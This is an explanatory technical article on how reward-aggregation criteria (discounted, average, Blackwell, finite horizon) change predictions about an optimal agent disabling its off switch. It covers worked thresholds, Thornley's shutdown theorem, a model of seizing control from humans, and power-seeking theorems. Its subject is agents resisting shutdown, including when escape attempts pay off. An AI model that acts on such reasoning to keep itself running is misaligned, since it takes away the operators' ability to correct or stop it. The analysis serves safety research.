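# How the choice of discounting criterion changes predictions about shutdown avoidance

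## The off-switch decision and four ways to add up reward

Reinforcement learning and dynamic programming, the older theory behind it, model an agent as choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Such an agent may have a reason to keep itself running, since it usually collects nothing more once someone switches it off. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's optimality criterion, which is the rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. A discounting agent gives a reward less weight the later it comes. An average-reward agent cares only about the long-run reward per step. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1, and a finite-horizon agent adds up undiscounted reward over a known number of steps. The four criteria lead to the same behaviour on many problems, but they can lead to different behaviour on shutdown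 even when the rewards, the switch and the penalty for tampering with it are the same.

The criteria are much older than the worry about shutdown. Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming treated both discounted and undiscounted reward. David Blackwell's "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962; abstract reprinted by the online archive Celebratio Mathematica) handled the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted ones and proved that some policy stays optimal for all discount factors near 1. Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* pointed out that the proof was nonconstructive. In 1969 Arthur Veinott supplied a method for finding such a policy, along with a series of increasingly strict criteria running from average reward to Blackwell's. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves.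 His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrated the argument with chess: if "being turned off means that you play no chess", then a good chess player should try to stay on. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), treated this as a design problem. It called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite default incentives to resist them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2014), described the aim as an agent that shuts down safely at the press of a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. None of the proposals examined in *Corrigibility* met all its requirements. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) joined the two lines of work in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which added shutdown to the standard model of dynamic programming and asked how reward maximisers behave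 there.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

That standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent picks one of the actions available in the current state. It receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a mobile robot approaching a docking station. The state is the robot's distance from the dock and its velocity, the action is an acceleration, and the reward is a penalty for being off target, moving fast and using the motor. The state includes velocity because the robot's next position depends on how fast it is already moving. "Markov" means that the state contains everything from the past that affects the future.

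A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It is stationary if the rule never changes with time, and deterministic if it never randomises. Grand-Clément and Petrik note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, in a model with finitely many states and actions, the discounted, average-reward and Blackwell criteria each have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. So for those criteria we need to compare only finitely many policies. The finite-horizon criterion is the exception, for a reason given below.

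A state is absorbing if every action in it leads straight back to it. Turner and colleagues define a terminal state the same way. An absorbing state with a reward of 0 is the usual way to represent the end of a game or task in a model that formally runs forever, and it works equally well for a machine that someone has turned off for good.

### An agent with an off switch

Consider an agent that can be in three states: working, disabled (the agent still runs, but the switch no longer works as intended) and off. In the working state, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step if it does its job, and at each step the switch fires with probability p = 0.01 and turns the agent off. The agent can instead spend one step disabling the switch, for a reward of −c on that step, with c = 10. After that, it again receives 1 per step, with a residual shutdown hazard q in place of p. The off state is absorbing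 and gives a reward of z per step, with z = 0 unless stated otherwise.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Leave the switch alone | 1 | Off with probability 0.01, otherwise still working |
| Working | Disable the switch | −10 | Disabled, with certainty |
| Disabled | Carry on working | 1 | Off with probability q, otherwise still disabled |
| Off | None | z (normally 0) | Off |

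Two conventions affect the arithmetic. The agent collects the reward for each step before the switch can fire, so a step that ends in shutdown still yields a reward of 1. The switch cannot fire during the step in which the agent disables it.

An agent that leaves the switch alone works for 1/p = 100 steps on average. It has about a 37% chance of still running after 100 steps, and less than a 1% chance after 500. Disabling the switch immediately loses the agent 11 steps' worth of reward, 10 for the disabling itself and 1 that it would have earned by working in that step. The agent then runs forever if q = 0, or for another 1,000 steps on average before it shuts down if q = 0.001.

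Only the working state offers a choice, so there are two stationary deterministic policies, "leave" and "disable". A criterion predicts shutdown avoidance if only "disable" is optimal under it, meaning that the optimal policy gives up some reward to stay on. If only "leave" is optimal, the criterion predicts that the agent accepts shutdown. If both are optimal, the criterion makes no prediction. Such ties are common under average reward.

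The agent must give up some reward to disable the switch, so its decision depends on how much weight the criterion gives to later steps. Without this penalty, almost any agent that gets more reward when on than when off would disable the switch, and the example could not distinguish between the criteria.

In this model the switch fires at random, whereas a human operator usually presses it for a reason, often something the agent did. The agent cannot lower p by behaving well, and it learns nothing from the fact that someone wants it off. The prediction is also about optimal policies, and a trained system may not follow one. Turner and colleagues, who also work with optimal policies, grant that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in high-dimensional environments. Still, the example isolates the effect of the criterion by holding everything else fixed.

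### The four criteria

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, counting from 0, and E is the expected value when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π.

**Discounted.** The agent maximises

V(π, s; γ) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The weights shrink fast enough that the far future hardly matters. At γ = 0.99, with no reward larger than 1, all rewards after the first 459 steps add at most 1 to the total.

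Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish problems with discounting built in from problems where the engineer adds it. γ describes the world when, for example, money earns interest or a run has a fixed chance of ending at each step, which makes γ a survival probability. Very often, though, γ is part of the solution method, used to keep an infinite sum finite and make the standard algorithms converge. A γ chosen for those reasons is no evidence that anyone wanted an impatient agent, but the optimal policy still depends on it.

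**Average reward.** The agent maximises the gain,

g(π, s) = lim E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(N − 1) ] / N, as N → ∞.

Any reward or penalty confined to a finite stretch of time does not affect this limit. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, show how odd that can be with a two-state model. In state 1, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1. Either choice moves it to state 2, which is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 per step. The gain is 1 under both choices, so an average-reward maximiser is indifferent between them.

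The bias repairs this. It is the total reward that a policy collects above or below its gain before it settles down,

h(π, s) = E[ (r(0) − g) + (r(1) − g) + … ],

and in Lewis and Puterman's model it comes to 99 for the choice of 100 and 0 for the choice of 1. (Where the chain cycles with a fixed period, the sum needs some averaging to converge. The off-switch example has no such cycles.)

**Blackwell.** A policy π is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ̄ < 1 such that

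V(π, s; γ) ≥ V(π′, s; γ) for every γ with γ̄ ≤ γ < 1, every state s and every policy π′.

In a finite model, at least one policy always manages this. That needs proof because the best policy could in principle keep changing as γ rises towards 1, and Grand-Clément and Petrik give a short one. For a fixed policy, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients involve γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, there is a last discount factor below 1 at which any two of them swap places, and beyond it the ranking never changes.

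The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal, because Grand-Clément and Petrik found models in which a policy that is not Blackwell optimal ties with it further up. No single discount factor below 1 exceeds the threshold in all models. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier bounds that, in the worst cases known, 1/(1 − threshold) grows like 2^(k/3) in the number of states k, so thirty extra states can multiply it by about a thousand. Whether an agent with γ = 0.99 will act as a Blackwell-optimal agent would therefore depends on the model.

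Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality belong to one family. Near γ = 1 the discounted value splits up as

V(π, s; γ) = g(π, s)/(1 − γ) + h(π, s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ → 1.

In Lewis and Puterman's example the two values are exactly 1/(1 − γ) + 99 and 1/(1 − γ). The gain term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a difference in gain eventually beats everything else. If the gains are equal, the bias decides. Veinott's ladder, also called sensitive or n-discount optimality, continues the same idea. A policy π is n-discount optimal if

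lim [ V(π, s; γ) − V(π′, s; γ) ] / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0, as γ → 1,

for every state s and every rival π′. Setting n = −1 gives gain optimality and n = 0 gives bias optimality, and each higher n can only shrink the set of optimal policies. Sometimes the bias is not the end of it. Dewanto and Gallagher show a three-state model in which two policies both collect a total of 2 before they reach an absorbing state that pays 0. Gain and bias are equal, and only at n = 1 does the policy that collects its reward sooner come out ahead. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) gives a limit to the climb: in a model with k states, a policy that is (k − 2)-discount optimal is already Blackwell optimal. The off-switch example has three states, so n = 1 is as far as anyone needs to go.

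**Finite horizon.** The agent knows that it has N steps and maximises

V(π, s; N) = E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(N − 1) ].

With a finite horizon of N steps, all N steps count equally and nothing after them counts. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so a stationary policy, which always treats a given state the same way, may not be enough. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the last seconds. The standard method starts at the final step and works backwards, finding the best action at each step given what will follow. An agent in the working state may therefore make a different off-switch decision with five steps left than with a thousand.

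### Recurrent classes and the off state

Where a policy ends up matters a great deal under the average-reward criterion and every criterion above it on Veinott's ladder. Fixing a stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with no more choices to make. The chain visits some states, called transient states, only finitely often. The rest fall into recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the chain cannot leave once inside and within which it can get from any state to any other. A chain with finitely many states always ends up in a recurrent class.

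An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. Otherwise it is multichain, meaning that under at least one policy the process can settle permanently in one of two or more separate sets of states. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, connect multichain models with irreversible decisions, such as a robot driving down a slope too steep to climb back up. They contrast these models with communicating ones, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy and can therefore undo any mistake.

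The off state has no exit, so it forms a recurrent class by itself under every policy. The agent can avoid shutdown if some policy, from some starting state, has a positive chance of never reaching the off state. Runs that never reach it must still settle in a second recurrent class, so the model is multichain. If instead every policy reaches the off state with probability 1 from every state, then all other states are transient, the off state is the only recurrent class, and the model is unichain.

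With q = 0 the example is of the avoidable kind. The disabled state is then absorbing too, and a run that starts there earns 1 per step forever, against 0 for a run that starts in the off state. Gain depends on the starting point, which cannot happen in a unichain model. It also obeys an equation of its own, which Yu and Heidt give as the first half of the optimality conditions for multichain problems. Writing g*(s) for the best gain available from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′,

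g*(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) g*(s′), summed over next states s′.

The equation contains no reward for the current step. It ranks actions only by g*, the best long-run average reward attainable from the states they lead to. Immediate rewards and penalties enter only in a further equation, which considers only the actions that attain the maximum in this one. In a unichain model g* is the same in every state, so every action attains the maximum and the equation rules out none of them.

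The example is in the unichain class if and only if q is above 0. The chance that a disabled switch has still not fired after N steps is (1 − q)ᴺ, which goes to 0 as N grows, however small q is. At q = 0.000001 the agent can expect a million steps of work, ten thousand times what it gets by leaving the switch alone, but the off state is still the only place it can settle, as it is at q = 0.01. No amount of testing could establish that a real switch has a q of exactly zero, because a long run without a shutdown is also consistent with a very small q.

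## A discounting agent that can pay to disable its off switch

For an agent that discounts, the off-switch decision is a comparison of two sums. Take q = 0, so that a disabled switch never fires. An agent that leaves the switch alone receives 1 now and, with probability 1 − p, is in the same position one step later, so the value of leaving satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V. An agent that disables the switch pays c now and receives 1 on every later step. Hence

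V(leave) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

V(disable) = −c + γ/(1 − γ).

With p = 0.01, c = 10 and γ = 0.99, leaving the switch alone is worth 50.25 and disabling it is worth 89, so the agent disables it. It would do so for any c below 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, almost five times the value used here. At γ = 0.95, leaving the switch alone is worth 16.8 and disabling it is worth only 9, so the agent accepts the risk of shutdown.

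### The threshold discount factor

Somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99 the decision changes, and it changes only once. Let D(γ) be the value of disabling minus the value of leaving. At γ = 0 it equals −(c + 1), since the agent loses the cost and one step of work and cares about nothing later. As γ approaches 1, the value of disabling grows without limit, while the value of leaving never exceeds 1/p = 100. In between, D always rises, because its slope is

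1/(1 − γ)² − (1 − p)/(1 − γ(1 − p))²,

and the first fraction has both the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. So D crosses zero at exactly one discount factor, γ*, and the agent disables the switch if and only if γ is above it.

To find γ*, write x = 1 − γ and set D to zero. After clearing fractions, this leaves a quadratic,

(c + 1)(1 − p)x² + (c + 2)p x − p = 0.

With c = 10 and p = 0.01, the equation becomes 10.89x² + 0.12x − 0.01 = 0. The positive root is x = 0.0253, so γ* ≈ 0.975. The threshold changes with the cost. The last column below shows 1/(1 − γ*), a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent has to care about.

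| Cost of disabling, c | Threshold γ* | 1/(1 − γ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 0.9991 | 1,093 |

Raising the cost from 10 to 1,000 lengthens the required horizon from 40 steps to more than a thousand. The threshold moves only from 0.975 to 0.9991, but that change looks small mostly because of the scale. For large costs, the required horizon approaches c + 1 + 1/p, because the agent has to look far enough ahead to recover the cost and the lost step, on top of the 100 steps of work it could have expected without disabling the switch.

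The same model appears in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, where disabling the switch stands for any successful seizure of control from humans. Saklakov proves that the threshold exists and is unique, and gives it in closed form for c = 0 as (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). The paper also turns the question round and asks for the largest cost the agent would pay at a given γ,

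c* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This gives the figure of 48.75. At γ = 0.999 the same agent would pay about 908, and at γ = 0.9 it would not disable the switch even for free, because disabling uses a step it could have spent working. In Saklakov's other worked case, with γ = 0.9 and a shutdown hazard of 10% per step, c* is about 3.74.

How much the agent will pay to disable the switch depends on the hazard as well as on its patience. If the switch fires with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.99 will pay at most 8.0, so in the example it would leave the switch alone. If the switch is certain to fire at the end of the current step, the agent will pay up to 98, its maximum under any hazard. A designer who knew that γ was 0.99 could therefore prevent disabling, in this model, with any penalty above 98. At γ = 0.999, the penalty would have to exceed 998.

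### Discounting as an ending nobody can prevent

The same numbers also apply to an agent that doesn't discount, but whose run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does. The chance that the run reaches step t is γᵗ, so the reward at step t adds γᵗ r(t) to the expected total. The sum over all steps equals the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher state this equivalence for endings that do not depend on the agent's actions, and their examples include engine failure, the death of an organism and someone shutting down a robot.

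An agent with γ = 0.99 in the off-switch example therefore behaves like an undiscounted agent with two off switches, only one of which it can reach. Each switch fires with probability 0.01 per step. If the agent leaves the reachable switch alone, it gets through each step with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and can expect 50.25 steps of work. If it disables that switch, it can expect 99 steps of work afterwards. Disabling the switch adds 48.75 expected steps of work, so the agent will give up as much as 48.75 steps' reward to do it.

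Discounting by γ has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. At γ = 0.9 that probability is 10%, so the run lasts only about ten steps on average whatever the agent does, and removing an additional 1% hazard hardly lengthens it. An impatient agent therefore accepts shutdown in this model because it would gain too little from disabling the switch.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the equivalence is limited, because a γ that is the same in every state and for every action cannot represent an ending that depends on what the agent does. The model therefore needs a separate state for an off switch that the agent can disable. Folding the switch into γ would leave out the agent's choice about whether to disable it.

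*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* treats discounting in the same way, which matters more below, where the hazard is uncertain. In engineering, the survival reading leads to discount factors very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that takes one step per hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. In the off-switch example, an agent with this γ would give up about 490,000 steps' reward to disable the switch. An engineer who sets γ to match how long a machine should last therefore gets an agent that almost no realistic penalty would deter from disabling its off switch.

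### What the model assumes

The formulas above rely on several assumptions that Saklakov states explicitly: an attempt to take control always succeeds, the shutdown hazard is fixed, the agent receives nothing after shutdown, and nobody can switch it off once it has escaped.

A patient agent may try to disable its off switch even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability σ and a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. The attempt is then worth −c + σγ/(1 − γ). With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent needs a 61% chance of success before it will try. At γ = 0.999 it needs only 10%, and at γ = 0.9999 about 1%. A very patient agent would accept nearly certain shutdown now for a small chance of running forever. This rather extreme conclusion depends on the switch staying disabled. If it could still fire, the value of disabling it would stay bounded however patient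 the agent was.

The fixed hazard is a stronger assumption. A real agent would be unsure how likely its operators were to switch it off, and would learn something from not having been switched off yet. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives how this uncertainty changes discounting. A known, constant hazard gives the usual exponential weights. If the agent's belief about the hazard rate instead follows a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/β)^α. This hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and slowly later, because a run that has already lasted a long time probably has a low hazard.

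Suppose the hazard in the off-switch example is either 0 or 0.02, with equal probability, so that its average is still 0.01. At γ = 0.99, leaving the switch alone is now worth 66.8 instead of 50.25, and the most the agent will pay to disable it falls from 48.75 to 32.2. With c = 10, it still disables the switch immediately. But if it cannot do so for the first 100 steps and nobody switches it off, the probability that the hazard is 0.02 drops from 50% to about 12%. The most the agent will pay is then under 7, so it leaves the switch alone. Operators who rarely use an off switch may therefore reduce an agent's reason to disable it without changing γ or the penalty.

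Saklakov also lets the human respond, either by trusting the agent or by shutting it down pre-emptively. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the agent loses nothing by confronting the human, because the human will expect a confrontation and shut the agent down first. I think the argument is weaker than it looks, because it holds the agent's gain from confrontation fixed while varying the human's choice.

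If a human who trusted the agent never used the switch, p would be 0, and the agent would lose c + 1 by disabling it, whatever the discount factor. The conflict therefore arises only if the human keeps using the switch at the same rate even while trusting the agent.

One of Saklakov's general claims is also broader than the formulas support. Drawing on the theorems of Turner and colleagues, Saklakov states that a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to confront humans for almost all reward functions. Yet in the paper's own model, an agent with γ = 0.95, p = 0.01 and a cost of 10 does better by cooperating. The claim should be limited to agents patient enough that γ exceeds the threshold γ*.

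### Patience without a reward function

The link between patience and shutdown does not depend on this particular model, or even on exponential discounting. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a theorem about agents that have preferences over whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. A number, the utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The theorem has four general conditions:

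- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- The agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Its preferences are complete: of any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive.

The remaining condition is patience, which concerns trade-offs within a trajectory between an early step with utility i and a later step with utility j, with the other steps held fixed. The agent is patient in this case if it would give up e at the early step to gain ke at the later one, and would refuse to gain e early if that meant losing le later. For a discounting agent with d steps between the two, both k and l must exceed 1/γᵈ.

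Another trajectory is identical to the original until the later step, when someone presses the shutdown button. By completeness, the agent either prefers one of these two trajectories or is indifferent between them. If it prefers the original, then by transitivity it also prefers the trajectory with the early sacrifice and the later gain to being shut down. If it prefers shutdown, then by transitivity it also prefers shutdown to the trajectory with the early gain and the later loss, so it will forgo e early on to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. In every case, the agent is willing to accept lower utility early on for a trajectory in which the button is not pressed, or for one in which it is.

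The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, and so the larger the sacrifice e it will make for a given later gain or loss. For example, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 will give up as much as 366 now for a gain of 1,000 that arrives 100 steps later, while an agent with γ = 0.9 will give up less than 0.03.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and shutting down after a second step with no discoveries. It will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts. A discounting agent prefers the 101 later facts whenever γ exceeds 50/101, or about 0.495, which is a very low discount factor by the standards of reinforcement learning.

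In the theorem, the agent accepts the early sacrifice e because the later gain ke repays it, not because it values staying on for its own sake. In the example, it makes the sacrifice for the 101 facts and attaches no value to an extra step without discoveries. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever have an action that makes this trade possible, but it shows that requiring a large sacrifice is not enough by itself to prevent tampering. Thornley finds it promising to train agents to be impatient, using a reward that shrinks over time, but an agent that cares little about later steps is also less useful. The open question is whether humans can make manipulating the button require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept, which in the off-switch example means keeping c above c*.

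Training might also give the agent an aversion to touching the button, which would work like a larger c even if disabling the button took no more time or energy. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the aversion might cover only the kinds of tampering seen in training, or might be too weak when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this approach leaves out the human's request. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could have very bad consequences, and an agent that cares about those consequences may come to prefer shutdown. Thorstad makes this objection to another of Thornley's theorems, which assumes that the agent is indifferent to attempts at button manipulation as such. The patience theorem doesn't use that assumption, but the objection does apply to the off-switch example, where an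 agent that disables its switch receives 1 per step no matter why anyone wanted it off. If the reward reflected the operators' concerns, a request would lower the value of disabling the switch, perhaps enough to change the decision, but it would have no effect if the reward counted only completed work.

### When patience favours shutdown

Thornley's conclusion is that patient agents will pay to prevent *or cause* shutdown, and the second half is not a technicality. Suppose that the off state pays 0.5 per step instead of 0. An agent facing shutdown can accept it, or it can resist, in which case it receives 1 per step for five steps and 0.4 per step forever after. It cannot change its mind later. Then

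V(accept) = 0.5/(1 − γ),

V(resist) = (1 − 0.6γ⁵)/(1 − γ).

The agent resists shutdown if γ⁵ is below 5/6, or γ below about 0.964. At γ = 0.9, resisting is worth 6.46 and accepting is worth 5. At γ = 0.99, resisting is worth 42.9 and accepting is worth 50. The impatient agent therefore resists shutdown and the patient one accepts it, the reverse of the original example.

Greater patience still raises the amount that an agent will eventually give up, but now the agent gives it up to be shut down rather than to stay on. It would give up 7.1 at γ = 0.99 and 97 at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent puts more weight on the long run, and the rewards determine whether it does better on or off over that time.

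The reversal depends on the agent being unable to accept shutdown later. If it could, then at every γ it would resist for five steps, collect the higher reward, and then accept. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) prove a general version of this for economic stopping problems, such as when to give up a search or close a project. A more patient agent never stops earlier if it can stop at any time and stopping never brings a negative payoff. They attribute the known exceptions to restrictions on when the agent may stop and to negative payoffs at termination. They also show that more patience can lead to earlier stopping when the agent controls its income as well as its stopping time. This second result covers agents whose actions affect both their reward and their chance of shutdown, so the first result does not determine how such agents behave.

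A rough test of how patience affects the agent's choice is to subtract the expected reward from accepting shutdown from the expected reward from resisting it at each step. In the original example, this difference is −11 at the first step and positive at every later one. In the reversed example, it is 0.5 for five steps and −0.1 from then on. By Descartes' rule of signs, as the discount factor rises, the preferred option can change no more times than these differences change sign. If resisting lowers expected reward at first and raises it afterwards, as in Saklakov's model, more patience can only turn acceptance into avoidance. If the differences change sign more than once, more patience can favor avoidance over some ranges of discount factors and acceptance over others.

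Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example of this. Their model isn't about off switches, but one of its options gives a reward of 1 and leads straight to an absorbing state with reward 0, which can stand for accepting shutdown. A second option gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 in turn before reaching the same state. Its value is 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and at γ = 1/2. The agent therefore accepts shutdown when γ is below 1/4, stays on when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and accepts shutdown again when γ is above 1/2. A third option gives rewards of 0, 8/3 and −16/9. Its value equals that of accepting shutdown at γ = 3/4 and is lower at every other γ, so the agent is also indifferent at γ = 3/4.

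The optimal policy can change more than twice as the discount factor varies. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of discount factors chosen in advance, there is a model with only two policies in which the optimal policy changes at exactly those factors. They choose the later rewards so that the second policy's polynomial passes through 1 at each of them. An experimenter who sees an agent accept shutdown at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.99 therefore can't conclude from this alone that it would accept it at γ = 0.95.

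In any one finite model, though, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. One may not exist for an agent that is unsure of the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case among them. *On the interplay between average and discount optimality in robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2025) gives an example in which the better of two actions keeps alternating however close γ gets to 1.

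## The average-reward theorem on shutdown avoidance

In the running example with q = 0, an agent that maximises average reward disables its off switch at any finite cost. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total reward never exceeds 100, so its average over N steps is at most 100/N, which goes to 0 as N grows. If it disables the switch at the first step, its total after N steps is N − 11 and its average goes to 1. If the cost were ten million, the total would be N − 10,000,001 and the average would still go to 1.

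The average-reward prediction does not depend on the size of the penalty for disabling the switch, or on the size of the hazard p as long as p is above 0. At p = 0.000000001, an agent that leaves the switch alone can expect a billion steps of work before shutdown, but it then stays off forever, so its gain is still 0. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 would not disable such a switch even if there were no penalty. At p = 0, both policies have a gain of 1, so the average-reward criterion makes no prediction. Leaving the switch alone has the higher bias, 0 compared with −11 for disabling it.

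The average-reward agent also has no reason to wait. Each step of delay carries a 1% chance of permanent shutdown, so waiting one step lowers its gain from 1 to 0.99, and no saving on the cost of disabling can make up for that. Only a penalty that recurs forever could deter it. A charge of more than 1 on every step after disabling would bring the gain below 0, and the agent would then leave the switch alone. (With any q above 0, both gains are 0 and the criterion is silent.)

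All this depends on the rewards in the example. Turner and colleagues instead let the rewards vary and asked how many reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown.

### Policies as counts of visits

In their model, reward depends only on the state. They describe a policy by its visit distribution, a list with one entry for each state x:

f(x) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in x at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

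Each entry f(x) is the expected number of visits to state x, with later visits discounted, and the entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's value is the sum of f(x)R(x) over all states. The environment therefore determines which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines which is best.

Their main illustration has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or the off state, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, where the agent cannot remain, and two inner states. The agent can remain in either inner state of the right room but only one in the left room, where it has to move back from the other. An agent that goes straight to the off state makes 1 discounted visit to the start and γ/(1 − γ) to the off state, which is 99 at γ = 0.99. An agent that settles in the right room makes γ discounted visits to the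 entrance and γ²/(1 − γ) to its chosen inner state, which is 98.01 at the same γ.

Turner and colleagues multiply a visit distribution by 1 − γ, let γ approach 1, and call the result a recurrent state distribution. It gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The start and the entrances have a share of 0 because the agent passes through them once. A policy's gain is the sum of each state's share times its reward, so two policies with the same recurrent state distribution have the same gain, regardless of which states they pass through first.

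From the start, the agent can reach six recurrent state distributions. It can stay off, stay in the left room's one resting state, alternate between the two left inner states, stay in either of the two right inner states, or alternate between those two. Alternating between the right inner states is never strictly best, because staying in the better one gives at least as high an average reward.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

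An orbit contains all the reward functions that result from reassigning one function's values among the states. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members.

Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. One option is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions for which only the first option is optimal as reward functions for which only the second is. An even split is enough, so the word is weaker than in ordinary use, but the condition has to hold in every orbit, including orbits of very unusual reward functions.

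Their Theorem 6.13 applies this test to two sets of recurrent state distributions, a smaller set D′ and a larger set D. It has two conditions:

- Swapping certain pairs of states turns every distribution in D′ into one in D.
- Any other distribution that could be strictly optimal shares no states with those in D′ or D.

Under these conditions, average-optimal policies end up in D for most reward functions. The proof pairs up the members of an orbit. Suppose that, for some reward function, D′ contains an optimal distribution and D does not. Swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states gives some distribution in D the gain that the best one in D′ had before, and doesn't change the gains of distributions outside both sets. D then contains an optimal distribution and D′ does not. Different reward functions have different partners, so the functions for which only D′ contains an optimal distribution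 cannot outnumber those for which only D does. If D also contains a potentially optimal distribution with no counterpart in D′, and every state's reward comes independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution, then an optimal policy is strictly more likely to end up in D than in D′.

Corollary 6.14 takes D′ to be a single state in which the agent remains forever, and D to be everything else it could do in the long run. The "most" result holds if the agent can reach at least one other state and remain there, and the strict version holds if there are at least two such states. For an ordinary state, this implies only that the agent tends not to settle there; a robot may still cross the middle of a room without staying in it. But an agent cannot leave the off state, so one that settles elsewhere has never entered it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown entirely.

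*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a reward function for the environment with two rooms. The reward is 3 in the off state, 2 in each left inner state, 1 in each right inner state, and 0 in the other three states. An agent with these rewards goes straight to the off state. There are 1,680 distinct ways to assign the same eight values to the states. Under average reward, only shutting down is optimal in 321 of them, only staying on is optimal in 1,210, and the two tie in 149.

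The running example is too small to illustrate this result. To attach the penalty for disabling to a state, add a fourth state for the step in which the agent disables the switch. The rewards are then 1 for working, −10 for disabling, 1 for disabled and 0 for off. There are twelve ways to assign these values to the four states. The agent can stay forever only in disabled or off, so the average-reward criterion compares only the rewards of those two states. Disabling the switch is optimal in five assignments, leaving it alone is optimal in five, and the two tie in the other two. The agent in the running example avoids shutdown because its rewards favour running, and counting permutations doesn't help explain why. If a disabled agent could choose among n tasks and do one of them forever, and all the rewards were different, the off state would be best in only 1 in n + 1 assignments.

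### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the movements of the player and the ghosts but discard the usual score, so any reward function over game states is possible. In the position they consider, going left immediately kills the player and leads to a "game over" state that shows the final configuration forever. Thousands of recurrent state distributions remain reachable if the player goes in other directions. The corollary implies that, for most reward functions, an average-optimal policy does not go left.

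This result is narrower than "Pac-Man tends to stay alive". Each final configuration is a separate terminal state, so a policy that leads to death on another square ten moves later also avoids the first death. Many of the outcomes counted in the theorem may be different ways to lose. The corollary also requires that the agent can reach some other resting state with certainty. If a ghost moves at random and the state includes its position, the player may not be able to reach any particular final configuration with certainty. The corollary would then not apply as it stands, though a similar tendency might still exist.

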